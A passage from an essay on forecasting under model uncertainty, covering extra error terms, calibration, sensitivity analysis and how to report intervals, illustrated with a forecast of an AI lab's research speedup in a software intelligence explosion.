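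### Is the extra width arbitrary?

A critic could object that the 30% weight and the 0.7 error term are invented. The original interval at least follows from stated inputs, whereas a forecaster can choose the extra width to make almost any outcome look unsurprising. A range that includes everything also doesn't help anyone make a decision.

The objection that these numbers are judgements is correct, but leaving them out is also a judgement. It sets the chance of a wrong formula to zero, which nobody involved believes. The original inputs are often no better founded than a guessed error of 0.7, since the forecaster has usually guessed the 1x to 4x range too.

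Forecasters can also base the extra width on evidence. Draper suggests choosing past dates, forecasting from each as if the later data didn't exist, and adjusting the weights until the forecasts match what happened as often as they should. Forecasters can also use disagreement between studies. Draper describes each estimate of the speed of light as the true value plus a bias specific to the experiment plus random error. If results vary more between laboratories than random error can explain, the excess indicates how large the biases are.

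These methods work best where forecasters have many past cases. A software intelligence explosion has none, so the width of the error term has to come from judgement or from cases that may not be comparable. The sensible response is to show the results for several widths, as in the tables above, and note which conclusions hold across them. The laboratory's chance of at least a 2x speedup is 97% with no error term and 91% with one of 0.7, so a decision that depends on 2x is fairly safe. The chance of more than 64x rises ninefold, so a decision that depends on it is less safe.

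### What to report

Forecasters should say what kind of interval they are reporting, because readers may take any range labelled "90% CI" for a statistical confidence interval. A range based on judgement should also come with a probability.

The conditions matter just as much, including the formula, the definition of the speedup, the meaning of each input range and which inputs the model holds fixed. If the model draws its factors independently, the forecaster should say why and give the interval for at least one plausible alternative. A short sensitivity analysis should show which inputs affect the conclusion most, including those set by judgement. Publishing the code lets others check it for mistakes. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way of removing many errors, and suggest asking a separate "red team" to argue against the result.

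The forecaster's own wider range should appear next to the model's interval, not in a later list of caveats. The Stanford group warned readers not to treat its central scenario as a forecast. But in its summary it concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast oil prices would rise, and its charts showed one line per model with no allowance for anything else.

For the laboratory, a full statement might be: "The model gives a median speedup of 8x in weekly progress and a 90% within-model interval of 2.4x to 26.6x. This assumes that the three factors multiply, are independent, and each have a 90% chance of being between 1x and 4x. With correlations of 0.5, the interval would be 1.5x to 44x. If one factor turned out not to have changed, the median would be 4x. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a bottleneck that the model leaves out, so the forecaster's overall median is 5.3x,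 with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 23x."
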